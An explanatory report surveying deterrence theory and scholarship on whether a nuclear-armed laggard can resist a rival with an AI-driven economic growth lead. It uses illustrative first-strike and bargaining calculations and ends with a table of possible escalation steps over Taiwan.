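# Does nuclear deterrence limit what a country can gain from an AI-driven growth lead?

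## The question and the ideas it rests on

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of discouraging another state from an attack, or from some other hostile act, by threatening nuclear retaliation. It has shaped relations between the great powers since the 1950s. Artificial intelligence raises a new question about it. If AI systems come to do most of the work of scientists, engineers and eventually factory workers, the country that uses them first or most widely could grow much faster than its rivals, until its economy is many times the size of theirs. In earlier centuries a gap like that would have gone a long way towards settling who gave orders to whom. Between nuclear powers it may not, and people who have thought about the matter hold two opposed views:

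- A poorer state whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack can refuse any demand that matters to it, however rich the state making the demand.
- A large enough lead buys the means to cancel those weapons, or else makes them irrelevant.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a poorer state can still refuse a richer one, because economic size stops deciding invasions once the defender can destroy the invader's cities. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had taken the opposite view in 2024, writing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that the advantage from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*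 (Pimpale, 2026) makes a narrower case that is easier to check. It argues that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, and that a country with that advantage could afford sensors and interceptors on a scale nobody can afford now.

The claim that a growth lead could make a nuclear power irrelevant is different from the claim that it could cancel that country's deterrent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which Russia keeps all its warheads, but automated American and Chinese industry reduces the rest of its influence to almost nothing. In this scenario, Russia may eventually collapse from within.

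In this report, the leader is the country with the growth lead, and the laggard is its nuclear-armed rival. Most writers treat the United States as the leader and China as the laggard, but Russia is a clearer example of a laggard because it has a huge arsenal and, by the LessWrong essay's estimate, almost no ability to compete in AI.

### How a nuclear force survives an attack

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. The Stockholm institute SIPRI (2026) estimates stockpiles of roughly 4,400 warheads for Russia, 3,700 for the United States, 620 for China, 225 for the United Kingdom and 60 for North Korea. For deterrence, a state's total matters less than the number of warheads it could still fire after an attack meant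 to destroy them all.

Since the early 1960s the United States has spread its long-range nuclear weapons across land, sea and air, an arrangement known as the triad (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The land-based missiles sit in silos, or reinforced underground tubes. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 400 deployed American missiles in silos, spread over several western states and ready to launch within minutes. An attacker knows where each silo is but needs almost a direct hit to destroy it, so destroying them all would take a very large attack. Submarines are hard to find because radar hardly penetrates seawater and they can stay submerged for months. The U.S. Department of Defense rates them the most survivable leg of the triad in its fact sheet *U.S. Nuclear Triad*. Crews can get bombers into the air early, and commanders can call them back.

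Russia and China also use mobile launchers, large trucks that carry missiles from one hiding place to the next. The United States has none. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that mobile launchers were politically unworkable there because nuclear missiles on the highway would frighten people too much. Britain relies only on submarines.

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. When two rivals both have this capability against each other, neither can start a nuclear war without inviting its own ruin, a condition called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Both terms describe a relation between two forces, so warhead counts alone can't show whether either applies. Kristensen and Korda think that China stores the vast majority of its warheads apart from their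 missiles and deploys perhaps 34. How many of China's 620 warheads would survive an attack depends on the attacker, the warning time and what the attacker can see. If US industry grew tenfold, a force that is safe from the United States today might no longer be safe.

Destroying a country's weapons is much harder than destroying its cities. An attack on weapons, which strategists call *counterforce*, requires exact, current knowledge of where many hidden or armoured objects are, and must destroy nearly all of them within minutes. Cities are large, unprotected and fixed in place. A counterforce attack that eliminated 99 per cent of 620 warheads would leave six, and six warheads on six cities would be the worst day in almost any country's history. The laggard also does not need to win on the battlefield before it can threaten those cities. Fearon, following the Cold War theorist Thomas Schelling,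 treats this as the core of the nuclear revolution, because before nuclear weapons, wealth protected a population mainly by paying for the army that stood in front of it.

Winter-Levy described to 80,000 Hours a long-running disagreement about how many surviving warheads are enough to deter. Most academic theorists hold that if a tenth of a large arsenal gets through, the result is so terrible that "winning" means nothing. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, which aims to reduce the harm from retaliation without eliminating it, on the view that losing two cities is far less bad than losing twenty. The answer depends on how much damage a particular leadership would accept for a particular prize, so engineering can't settle it. The disagreement matters a good deal for a growth lead, because a richer country could plausibly buy a reduction in damage long before it could buy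 safety. If damage limitation counts for something, the lagging country's deterrent can weaken gradually.

### Three ways a second strike could fail

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed alongside Winter-Levy on 80,000 Hours, divides the possible failures into three.

The attacker could destroy the defender's nuclear forces. A completely successful attack of this kind is usually called a splendid first strike, or a disarming first strike. The attacker would have to find and hit the silos, submarines, mobile launchers and bombers more or less at once. It would also have to overcome *launch on warning*, the policy of some nuclear states to fire when sensors report incoming missiles, before any have landed.

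The attacker could block the orders to retaliate. A retaliating government has to detect the attack, decide how to respond, and get a valid command to its crews. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems supporting that chain in the United States, and the Modern War Institute at West Point cites an estimate of more than 250. Breaking such a network might only delay retaliation, and some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may instruct the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic system, Perimeter, for the same situation, and Russia reportedly still maintains it.

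The attacker could also intercept the missiles after launch. The obstacle has been the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends on nuclear delivery. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defence loses on cost however well the interceptor works. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the defence would win on cost. But interceptors can't stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb in a shipping container.

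These failures multiply together, which is easy to miss when each one looks unlikely alone. In an invented example, a laggard has 600 missiles with one warhead each. One in ten survives the attack, launch orders reach half of the survivors in time, and one in five of those launched gets past the defences, so six warheads arrive. None of the leader's three efforts came close to perfection, yet together they stopped 99 per cent of the arsenal. The laggard can also improve its odds at each stage. Guaranteeing that launch orders arrive in time would double the six warheads to twelve, and doubling the number of survivors as well would raise that to 24. At most a few governments know the true values, and quite possibly none do.

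### What the leader would have

A growth lead is an advantage in total output and industrial capacity that one country gains by using advanced AI earlier or more widely than its rivals. It would probably start with cognitive work. A country could run many copies of an AI system as researchers, designers, programmers and administrators, limited mainly by its supply of computer chips and electricity. If robots then took over physical work as well, some of the output could be invested in more machine labour, which would produce more output. *Situational Awareness* suggests growth rates in the tens of per cent a year. An economy growing at 30 per cent a year becomes nearly fourteen times as large in a decade, while one growing at 3 per cent expands by about a third. If two countries started with economies of equal size and grew at these rates, one would be about ten times as large as the other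 after a decade. Tom Davidson goes further in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a tentative essay that considers how a leader might produce more than 99 per cent of world output.

A country can have the best AI without having a growth lead. It might sell its models to everyone, or fail to use them well at home. According to the Modern War Institute article, broadly useful technologies such as electricity have taken years or decades to spread through economies. The two kinds of lead also have different military consequences. Winter-Levy pointed out to 80,000 Hours that rivals might never notice a sudden improvement in how a state analyses the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collects. They would almost certainly notice an industrial boom that filled the oceans with sensors. An advantage in production therefore gives the laggard more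 warning than an advantage in software, and a growth lead defeats deterrence only if it still does so after the laggard has responded to that warning.

A country that has fallen behind may not be able to respond quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States formally began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. A leader growing at 30 per cent a year would multiply its output about eighteenfold in that time.

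Writers on AI often describe the end of such a process as a *decisive strategic advantage*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Forethought quotes, coined the term for advantages "sufficient to enable" their holder "to achieve complete world domination". Later definitions differ. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), the phrase means an ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, applies it to a state that can disable every other nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage. A country might meet one of these definitions and fail another, for example by owning nearly everything while still being unable to disarm Russia, or by being able to disarm Russia without knowing how to govern it. Winter-Levy's complaint that the phrase conflates many different things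 seems right.

### What a lead might buy

A country with a growth lead might seek four kinds of gain. Conquest means taking the laggard's territory or replacing its government by force. Coercion on vital interests means using threats to get a comparable result, such as making the laggard cede a province or give up its weapons. Influence on lesser matters means swaying things the laggard's government would hate to lose but would not risk its cities for, such as the outcome of a war in a third country. Possession of most future wealth means owning most of what the world will later produce. This includes the growth frontier, which is the output, markets and resources that no one yet holds, some of them in space.

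Deterrence limits some of these much more than others, depending on who must make the threat. Strategists distinguish deterrence, a threat meant to stop an action, from compellence, a threat meant to make another state do or give something. The laggard only has to deter conquest. The leader must cross the border, and a regime facing its own end has little reason left to hold back its nuclear weapons. The laggard is in a similar position when the leader tries to coerce it on vital interests, since it can refuse the demand and threaten to escalate if the punishment goes too far.

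The laggard's nuclear threat is hard to believe on lesser matters. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, observe that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to justify the risk of a Russian strike. They conclude that a country that lost the AI race could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its power to act elsewhere, while the winner could start proxy wars with impunity. Cold War theorists called this kind of effect the stability-instability paradox, in which safety from all-out nuclear war makes it less risky to start smaller conflicts or apply pressure.

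A leader can grow richer without demanding anything from its rivals. It can trade, build and expand at home, and later in space, where nearly all of the sun's energy goes unused. Forethought stresses that this route to dominance requires no aggression, but sets aside whether rivals would intervene by force. If a lagging country used nuclear threats to stop the leader, it would be the one practising compellence, by demanding that the leader slow down or hand over a share of its wealth. It would have to convince the leader that it would accept its own destruction over the leader's economic growth.

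A working second strike could block conquest and coercion on vital interests but leave the leader free to collect the other gains from its growth lead. The boundary between what deterrence blocks and what it allows is not firm. The nuclear threshold is the point at which pressure makes a nuclear state willing to risk nuclear use, and nobody can say in advance where it is, perhaps not even the government concerned. A string of small losses could add up to a vital one. A leader that owned most of the world's industry could also spend some of its wealth on submarine-hunting drones and interceptors, which would make conquest and coercion possible again.

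### Where the evidence comes from

No nuclear state has faced a rival whose economy pulled away at anything like 30 per cent a year, so all the evidence is indirect. Theories of deterrence and models of growth and bargaining show what follows from their assumptions, and most of the argument is about those assumptions. History offers examples of real disparities, such as the United States and South Korea, which together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still cannot make it do much that it doesn't want to do, Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours. But that gap did not come from machines that could also redesign the richer side's weapons every few months. Statistical studies pool many past disputes and have the same limitation. Cost and engineering analyses deal with the weapons directly, but they rely on public information, and there is now less of it. Kristensen and Korda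 note that the New START treaty, which had yielded official data on American and Russian deployments, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Scenarios can describe the fast-growth case itself, but what they describe is invented. Budgets and deployments show what governments fear, but those fears may be mistaken.

Even a leader that had built everything it thought it needed for a disarming strike could not fully test it in advance. Fearon calls such a strike a "one off", untestable in a way that an air traffic system is not, because thousands of steps have to work together the first time. An attacker cannot rehearse against the rival's real submarines, or try out its malware on the rival's real command network, without risking the war it hopes to win with few losses. The lagging country is protected for as long as the leader's government is unsure the strike would work.

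## What deterrence theory says about a richer rival

The argument that a poor country can refuse a rich one goes back to 1966, when Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, distinguished brute force from the power to hurt. Brute force takes or holds things directly, as when an army occupies a province. Its value depends on the opponent's strength, since ten divisions are a lot against two and very few against fifty. The power to hurt works by giving the other side a reason to comply. Schelling writes that opposing strengths "may cancel each other" but "pain and grief do not". The other side's ability to hurt back therefore does not reduce a country's power to hurt, though it may well make that country less willing to use it.

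Until 1945 a country usually had to win a war before it could inflict its worst violence on the enemy's population. Persian, Greek and Roman armies enslaved whole populations after defeating their defenders, and the losers could do nothing similar in return. Schelling calls military victory "the price of admission" to this kind of violence. Aircraft might have changed that in the world wars, but with conventional explosives they could not do enough damage to Germany or Britain quickly enough to decide the European war before the armies did. Germany's V-2 rocket could reach London, but its conventional warhead was also too weak to decide the war.

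Schelling argues that nuclear warheads let a country do enormous harm within hours to an enemy whose army is still undefeated. Killing on that scale was already possible against a defenceless enemy. By August 1945 Japan was defenceless, and the United States could eventually have killed most of its people by bombing, blockade and disease without straining the American economy. A leader with ten times the laggard's output could field something like ten times the forces, but they would not make a warhead that reached Los Angeles any less destructive.

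Kenneth Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that advances in one country's weapons need not make another's nuclear deterrent obsolete, because a deterrent force only has to be able to punish an attacker afterwards, whereas a defensive force has to be able to stop the attack. When Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, older battleships became obsolete because they might have had to fight it. Better American missiles do not make Russian ones obsolete, because the two do not fight each other. If that is right, many of the improvements AI could make to the leading country's weapons would not weaken the lagging country's deterrent. Waltz allowed one exception, a breakthrough in missile defence. A breakthrough in finding missiles before launch would now be another. Most of the debate about growth leads is over whether AI would produce either breakthrough.

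Waltz (1990) also argues, in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, that nuclear weapons offer "the possibility of security at reasonable cost". But he did not think they made countries equal. In his 1981 paper, he attributes the strength of the great powers to their immense resources as well as their warheads, because resources let them generate every other kind of power.

Robert Jervis, another political scientist, did much to turn these ideas into what scholars now call the theory of the nuclear revolution. It starts from the claim that nobody can win an all-out nuclear war. *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (d'Ambruoso 2021) summarises Jervis's view that such a war could begin only by self-fulfilling prophecy, when one side becomes convinced that the other is about to strike. Two of the theory's implications set out in *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) concern growth. A nuclear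 state has no need to attack a rival whose economy is pulling ahead, because the rival cannot turn its growth into a military victory. For the same reason, it can accept a trade deal from which the rival gains more. Jervis also held that the side defending the status quo has an advantage in bargaining, and that mutual vulnerability magnifies it, because the outcome then depends on resolve rather than strength.

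A government that fully believed this account of deterrence could see a rival's economy grow at 30 per cent a year without any military alarm, but probably no real government would react that way.

### From a wrestling match to an auction

James Fearon's chapter "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, applies this reasoning to AI. Fearon uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to cover everything from current language models to superintelligence, because the argument should hold at any of those levels.

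Without nuclear weapons, a country with a growth lead would be able to build a stronger military and use it to take territory. Nuclear weapons let a weaker country deter invasion, which is how North Korea stays safe from countries vastly richer than itself. AI could make the leader's economy and army far larger without making it able to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

Fearon argues that the leader would need either a successful disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence to repair it. He expects neither, because the leader could not test a disarming strike beforehand and the laggard would have many ways to make both harder, including decoys and bombs hidden in advance on the leader's own soil.

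Nuclear powers still come into conflict, but the conflict takes a different form. Fearon compares an intense great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which the stronger party may throw the weaker even if it cares less about the result. Between nuclear powers, the same conflict is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, and the side willing to run more risk wins. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still put its missiles on alert or fire a single warhead, and the other side then has to decide whether the prize is worth a still higher risk.

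Suppose that a nuclear war would do 1,000 units of damage to each side. The laggard's government values its own survival at 400 units, and the leader values replacing that government at 50. Standing firm makes sense for either side as long as the chance of avoiding war, multiplied by its stake, exceeds the chance of war multiplied by the damage. On these invented numbers, the leader can accept a risk of war of up to about 5 per cent and the laggard up to about 29 per cent, so the leader backs down first. If the leader's economy grows tenfold while the stake and the damage stay the same, it still backs down at about 5 per cent.

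The leader has the advantage in disputes it cares more about. Conventional strength also still matters, because it can determine which side has to raise the bid. Fearon says only that the balance of interests becomes *at least as important* as the balance of power. The auction becomes more dangerous as both sides care more, and Fearon gives Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as examples. A laggard that successfully refuses a demand may have run a real risk of nuclear war to do so.

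Critics could object that Fearon underrates what a superintelligence might invent. Fearon replies that anyone can win this kind of argument by imagining a new power each time the last one meets a countermeasure, and compares this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Fearon therefore suggests limits that would apply to any intelligence. For example, an AI could not foresee an order that a general had chosen by flipping coins in private, and it could not forecast complex events exactly if it lacked the necessary information. Fearon concedes that an AI able to brainwash a country's leaders would defeat deterrence, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

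These limits are real but fairly loose. Choosing a missile truck's route at random can keep a rival from predicting which road it will take tomorrow, but it doesn't hide the truck from a sensor that is already following it.

### What a first strike would have to be worth

A leader might also consider attacking deliberately, in the hope of disarming the laggard. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple condition for when that would pay, drawing on the game theorist Robert Powell's work on nuclear brinkmanship. Let *V* be the gain from a successful strike, π the chance that it disarms the rival, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of carrying it out. Waiting preserves the status quo, which counts as zero. The expected value of striking is then

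$$\pi V - (1 - \pi)D - I$$

and the strike pays only if this is above zero. Setting it equal to zero and solving for *V* gives the smallest gain that would justify the attack:

$$V = \frac{I + (1 - \pi)D}{\pi}$$

The following table gives this threshold for *D* = 1,000 and *I* = 10, and shows how it changes if the strike becomes ten times cheaper or the damage ten times smaller.

| Chance of disarming the rival (π) | *D* = 1,000, *I* = 10 | Cheaper strike: *I* = 1 | Less damage: *D* = 100 |
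|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,100 | 9,010 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 1,002 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 122 | 112 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 20 | 11 | 11 |

Deterrence weakens a great deal before a disarming strike becomes certain to work. To justify a strike with an even chance of working, the prize would have to be worth slightly more than the destruction the leading country risks. At a 90 per cent chance, it would have to be worth only about an eighth as much, and at 99 per cent about a fiftieth.

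The leader's wealth does not appear in the formula. It can lower the cost of the strike, but at even odds a tenfold reduction in that cost moves the threshold only from 1,020 to 1,002. Wealth has a large effect only if it changes something else, for example by buying sensors and weapons that raise π, or interceptors and shelters that reduce *D*. It could also change the gain. A conquered laggard might be worth more to a country with the machines to exploit its land and minerals, or less to a country that can double its own output in under three years by growing at 30 per cent a year.

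Growth may even make the leader more cautious, because a richer country has more to lose. If its economy doubles and it values its cities twice as much, *D* rises to 2,000, and the threshold at π = 0.9 goes from 122 back up to 233.

The leader bases its decision on its own estimate of π. If it believes a strike has a 90 per cent chance of success when the true figure is 50, then with a prize of 200 it expects to gain 70, but the strike's real expected value is minus 410. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A laggard that feared its rival was close to a workable first strike might attack early, even if the fear was mistaken.

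Tan introduces the nuclear formula mainly as a contrast to the race to build AGI. In Tan's model of that race, a catastrophe harms the country that deploys first and the country that waits equally, so its size doesn't affect the choice between deploying and waiting, and it deters neither country. But the model also assumes that the winner dominates the loser in every domain and has no second strike to fear, whereas Fearon's central argument is that a nuclear-armed loser could still strike back.

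### Two cities or twenty

Another group of scholars thinks a determined country can reduce *D* and would gain a great deal by doing so. Avey reviews several of their books, including *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press and *The Revolution that Failed* by Brendan Green, both published in 2020. Lieber and Press argue that the survivability of nuclear forces has risen and fallen over time, and that better accuracy, sensors, data processing and AI are now eroding it. Green describes how the parts of an attack could support one another. Disrupting the enemy's command system would give the attacker's weapons time to hit their targets, leaving missile defences to face only a partial and disorganised retaliation. None of the three says this would be easy or attractive, but they think one side might be able to win if the stakes were high enough.

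This is the reasoning behind damage limitation, and behind the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Matthew Kroenig, another critic of the nuclear revolution, argues that a country that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can accept more risk of one, so superiority makes its threats more credible in bargaining. In the invented auction, if defences and counterforce weapons cut the leader's expected damage from 1,000 to 100, the most risk it can accept rises from 5 per cent to 33 per cent, above the laggard's 29 per cent. The leader then wins the auction, although the laggard can still destroy some of the leader's cities.

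Defenders of the nuclear revolution reply that politically significant damage does not fall in proportion to the number of warheads. Waltz's *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) used China's arsenal at the time as an example. China had five to seven missiles that could hit almost any American target and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. The missiles were vulnerable because they were immobile and used liquid fuel. Waltz asked whether the United States would risk Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego by assuming that it had counted the missiles correctly and could destroy all of them on the ground. He held that two countries have nuclear parity once both have second-strike forces, however unequal those forces are.

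The disagreement is about how the harm to the leader grows with the number of warheads that hit it. Suppose the leader puts the harm from sixty warheads on sixty cities at 1,000. If every city counts the same, the harm from six warheads would be 100, and cutting sixty to six would raise the leader's limit in the auction from 5 per cent to 50. If the first few cities account for most of the harm, it might be 700 for six warheads, and the limit would rise only to about 7 per cent. Nobody knows how to measure this relationship, and it probably differs from one leadership to another.

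Waltz seems more persuasive about a peacetime attack on a country that has done nothing to provoke it. For a government that is growing richer anyway, few gains are worth losing several cities. Lieber and Press are much more persuasive about wars that have already started. They argue that a small or vulnerable arsenal can deter an attack in peacetime but invite one in wartime, when the opponent has a strong motive to destroy it before its owner can use it. Their example is the Soviet Union in the 1950s, whose minimal force made American aggression less likely but increased the damage the Soviets would have suffered in a war.

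The threshold formula fits their claim if one drops the assumption that waiting carries no expected loss. If the leader thinks that nuclear war is probably coming anyway and that waiting means an average loss of 100, the gain needed to justify a first strike at π = 0.9 falls from 122 to about 11. Fearon recognises this danger. He accepts that AI could improve first-strike options enough to reduce the expected damage, and he considers mutual fear in an intense crisis a more likely cause of nuclear war than a planned attack. He also expects the laggard to answer any such improvement by making its forces harder to destroy. How fast it could do so depends on politics and organisation, which the theory does little to explain.

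Avey defends the nuclear peace on different grounds. If arsenals and command systems are as fragile as the critics think, a conventional war between nuclear powers could easily get out of control. A submarine might sink by accident, or an attack on ordinary radar might look like the start of a disarming strike. Leaders who know this have more reason to avoid fighting at all. The argument is plausible, but peace would then depend on leaders staying afraid of losing control.

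### Would anyone carry out the threat?

If a first strike destroyed all but six of the laggard's missiles and left its cities standing, the laggard could fire the six and kill millions of people in the leader's country, but the leader would very likely destroy the laggard's cities in return. Surrender would save those cities. A leader that expected the laggard to reason this way might decide that the laggard's deterrent was a bluff.

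Doubt about whether the laggard would retaliate could matter as much as a large improvement in weapons. If a leader sees a 50 per cent chance that its strike will fail, and a 20 per cent chance that the laggard would then fire, its total risk of retaliation is 10 per cent. If the laggard surrenders whenever it holds its fire, the leader is in the same position as one whose strike has a 90 per cent chance of success. It then needs a gain of only 122, rather than the 1,020 it would need if the laggard were certain to fire after a failed strike.

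Some threats, however, need little proof. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that when Churchill promised the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had rechecked the calculations first. People expect a country to defend its homeland, even hopelessly. Britain's declaration of war over Poland was a policy choice, and a threat to make such a choice is harder to make believable. A laggard's threat to retaliate for an attack on its own territory is believable for the same reason Churchill's promise was. Britain's sealed letters to submarine commanders and Russia's Perimeter system make the threat more credible still, because they allow retaliation after the leaders who might have preferred surrender are dead.

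West Berlin was a much harder case. It lay about 100 miles inside hostile territory, surrounded by overwhelming conventional forces. According to one contribution to the *Book Review Roundtable* on Jervis's work in the *Texas National Security Review*, Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy knew the city was indefensible against a determined assault. Only the threat to use nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union made its defence conceivable, and attempts to find an option between surrender and all-out nuclear war seemed bound to fail.

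Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of nuclear war. A state may be unable to convince anyone that it would deliberately start a nuclear war that would destroy it, but it can take steps that make such a war more likely to start by accident or loss of control. Fearon's auction grew out of this idea. Avey finds two problems with Schelling's idea. If both sides raise the risk, war becomes more likely, which is an odd result for a theory meant to explain peace. And if the defender of the status quo has more resolve than the challenger, it is unclear why the defender would need to take risks, or why the challenger would expect risk-taking to work.

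Rivals often disagree about which of them is the defender. Green and the historian Francis Gavin both argue that in the superpower crises of 1958 to 1962, the status quo was in dispute and each side could expect the other to back down first. A growth lead would create the same disagreement. The leader might regard its expansion as ordinary economic activity, while the laggard might see it as a gradual attack on its position. The laggard might then regard its own demand for a halt as defensive, although by the usual definitions it would be compellence.

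The political scientist Scott Sagan doubts that deterrence can rely on rational governments at all, a view that The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* sets against Waltz's. Sagan argues that nuclear weapons are controlled by "imperfect humans inside imperfect organizations", and that deterrence between India and Pakistan will eventually fail. A laggard with such imperfect organisations is more likely to start a war nobody wants. It is also more likely to fire its six surviving missiles when a perfectly calculating government would not, so the leading country has less reason to count on its surrender.

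### How governments behaved in the Cold War

The superpowers kept competing after each had a secure second strike, though they could have stopped if nuclear weapons had made relative strength unimportant. A review in Providence (2020) quotes the puzzle that Lieber and Press set out to solve: "If nuclear-armed countries are fundamentally secure from attack, why don't they act accordingly?" Green concludes from declassified documents of the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations that the superpowers did not seem to believe the theory. Those administrations used the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks to restrict the Soviet advantage in numbers while improving the quality of American weapons, where the United States was ahead.

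Some leaders had rejected its premises earlier and more openly. During the 1955 crisis with China over disputed islands, Eisenhower suggested that nuclear weapons could be used "like a bullet or anything else", according to War on the Rocks' *Was There a Nuclear Revolution?*.

Defenders of the theory have often answered that it is a guide to what governments should do, and have blamed the arms race on misguided thinking and bureaucracies. Sagan, in the *Book Review Roundtable* on Green's book, also wants to give organisational and bureaucratic forces more weight than Green does. The critics think the governments had sound strategic reasons to compete, because a force that was safe one year might not be a few years later.

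Fearon's argument can withstand most of this criticism. It depends on a surviving nuclear force deterring invasion, not on countries ceasing to race, spy or look for advantages. Fearon expects costly and dangerous arms racing if AI weakens second-strike forces. The critics largely agree with Fearon about invasion. Avey reports that all four books under review accept that nuclear weapons have made major war less likely between the countries that have them, and Gavin writes that great-power wars of conquest have largely disappeared.

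Avey is less comfortable with that concession than the critics are. If the theory was wrong about arms races, alliances and crises, it may have been right about peace only by luck. Changing norms, trade and the distribution of power could also explain why the great powers have not fought one another. Statistical studies that control for these factors have had mixed results.

Green's idea of *efficient competition* is a more specific objection to the claim that wealth no longer matters. A country that generates military power more cheaply than its rival in some part of the arms race can make the rival divert resources to keep up. Green argues that this pressure may eventually lead the rival to change its foreign policy, for instance by no longer contesting a region. The stronger country does not need to be capable of a first strike for this to work. A laggard could spend enough to keep its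 missiles safe and remain impossible to invade, but have too little left to defend its interests elsewhere.

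## Pressure below the nuclear threshold

A country that falls behind can be safe from invasion and still lose a good deal in smaller disputes. In 1954, soon after the first hydrogen bombs, the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart suggested that if the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely, it would make limited wars of local aggression more likely. The political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the idea its standard form in a 1965 essay, reporting a point "often made in the strategic literature": the more stable the nuclear balance, the less stable the overall balance at lower levels of violence. Jervis restated it in 1984, and scholars came to call it the stability-instability paradox.

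Michael Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) notes that later writers dropped a hedge from Snyder's essay, "but one could argue precisely the opposite". Snyder had good reason to hedge. When each side has a secure second strike, neither can credibly threaten all-out war over a limited provocation, but Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* points out that this would make limited provocations safe only if small wars could never grow into large ones. A state that starts a small fight therefore also creates some chance of a nuclear war that neither side wants. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, and the incident convinced President Kennedy that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue.

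The two halves of the paradox therefore undermine each other. Two governments have little reason to avoid a border war unless they think it might go nuclear, and if it might, neither is really safe. Suppose each side would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war and a strip of disputed land is worth 5. If a clash over the land has a one in 10,000 chance of going nuclear, the expected loss is 0.1 and the clash looks worthwhile. At one in 50, the expected loss is 20 and the clash no longer looks worthwhile. Whether a growth lead helps below the nuclear threshold depends heavily on how likely the two governments think escalation is.

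### The leader's options

The leading country could build overwhelming conventional forces around disputed territory. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, accepts that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear power, and compares this to how drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But Fearon expects the technology to favour the defender once both sides have it, because an attacker has to cross open ground under better surveillance and more accurate fire.

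Export controls and sanctions can widen the growth gap. If the laggard depends on foreign chips or machine tools, the leader can slow its growth by refusing to sell them, and the laggard could not credibly threaten nuclear war over a refused sale. Western governments have kept heavy sanctions on Russia since 2022 without provoking nuclear use. The leader could also arm and fund the laggard's opponents in other countries. The cost of doing so would shrink every year relative to the leader's economy.

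The leader can also deny cyber operations. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes possible automated attacks on a rival's factories, economic growth and military research, each too small or too obscure to justify a war. Over time, these attacks would widen the lead that made them possible. Fearon adds that cyber intrusions would make both sides less sure that any complicated military operation would work, because neither could tell sabotage from faults in its own systems. This uncertainty might discourage war. But if the leader alone could find and remove such intrusions, its conventional forces could gain a large advantage, at least for a while.

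Each of these tools can become a threat to a rival's survival. Pakistan's nuclear threshold "remains vague", according to the BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?*, but in 2001 Khalid Kidwai, who ran the body that manages Pakistan's arsenal, outlined four red lines: a major loss of territory, the destruction of critical military assets, economic strangulation and political destabilisation. Conventional attacks, sanctions and support for a rival's domestic opponents could cross all four if the leader took them far enough. Whether pressure stays below the threshold depends mostly on how hard the leader pushes, and only partly on which tool it picks.

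### Taiwan

Suppose the United States has the growth lead and wants to keep Taiwan out of Beijing's control, perhaps eventually making it independent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* sketches a gradual approach in which the United States would build up its conventional advantage while using AI-assisted propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war over the island would end in an embarrassing defeat.

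The table below lists steps such a campaign might include and whether each would affect interests China would plausibly risk nuclear war for. China has not published a list of those interests, so the last column is a judgement.

| American step | What China could lose | Vital interest? |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter export controls on chips and machinery | Some growth and military modernisation | No |
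| More arms and training for Taiwan | Part of its military advantage over the island | No, while Taiwan's legal status stays ambiguous |
| Deniable cyberattacks on factories and research | Output and time | No, unless they reach nuclear command systems |
| Many more missiles, drones and submarines nearby | The option of taking Taiwan by force | Probably not, unless the same weapons can hunt China's nuclear forces |
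| A blockade of fuel and food | Its economy and domestic order | Yes |
| Recognition of Taiwan as an independent state | Territory it claims, and perhaps the Communist Party's hold on power | Yes |
| Strikes on missile bases on the mainland | Conventional forces, and possibly part of its deterrent | Yes |

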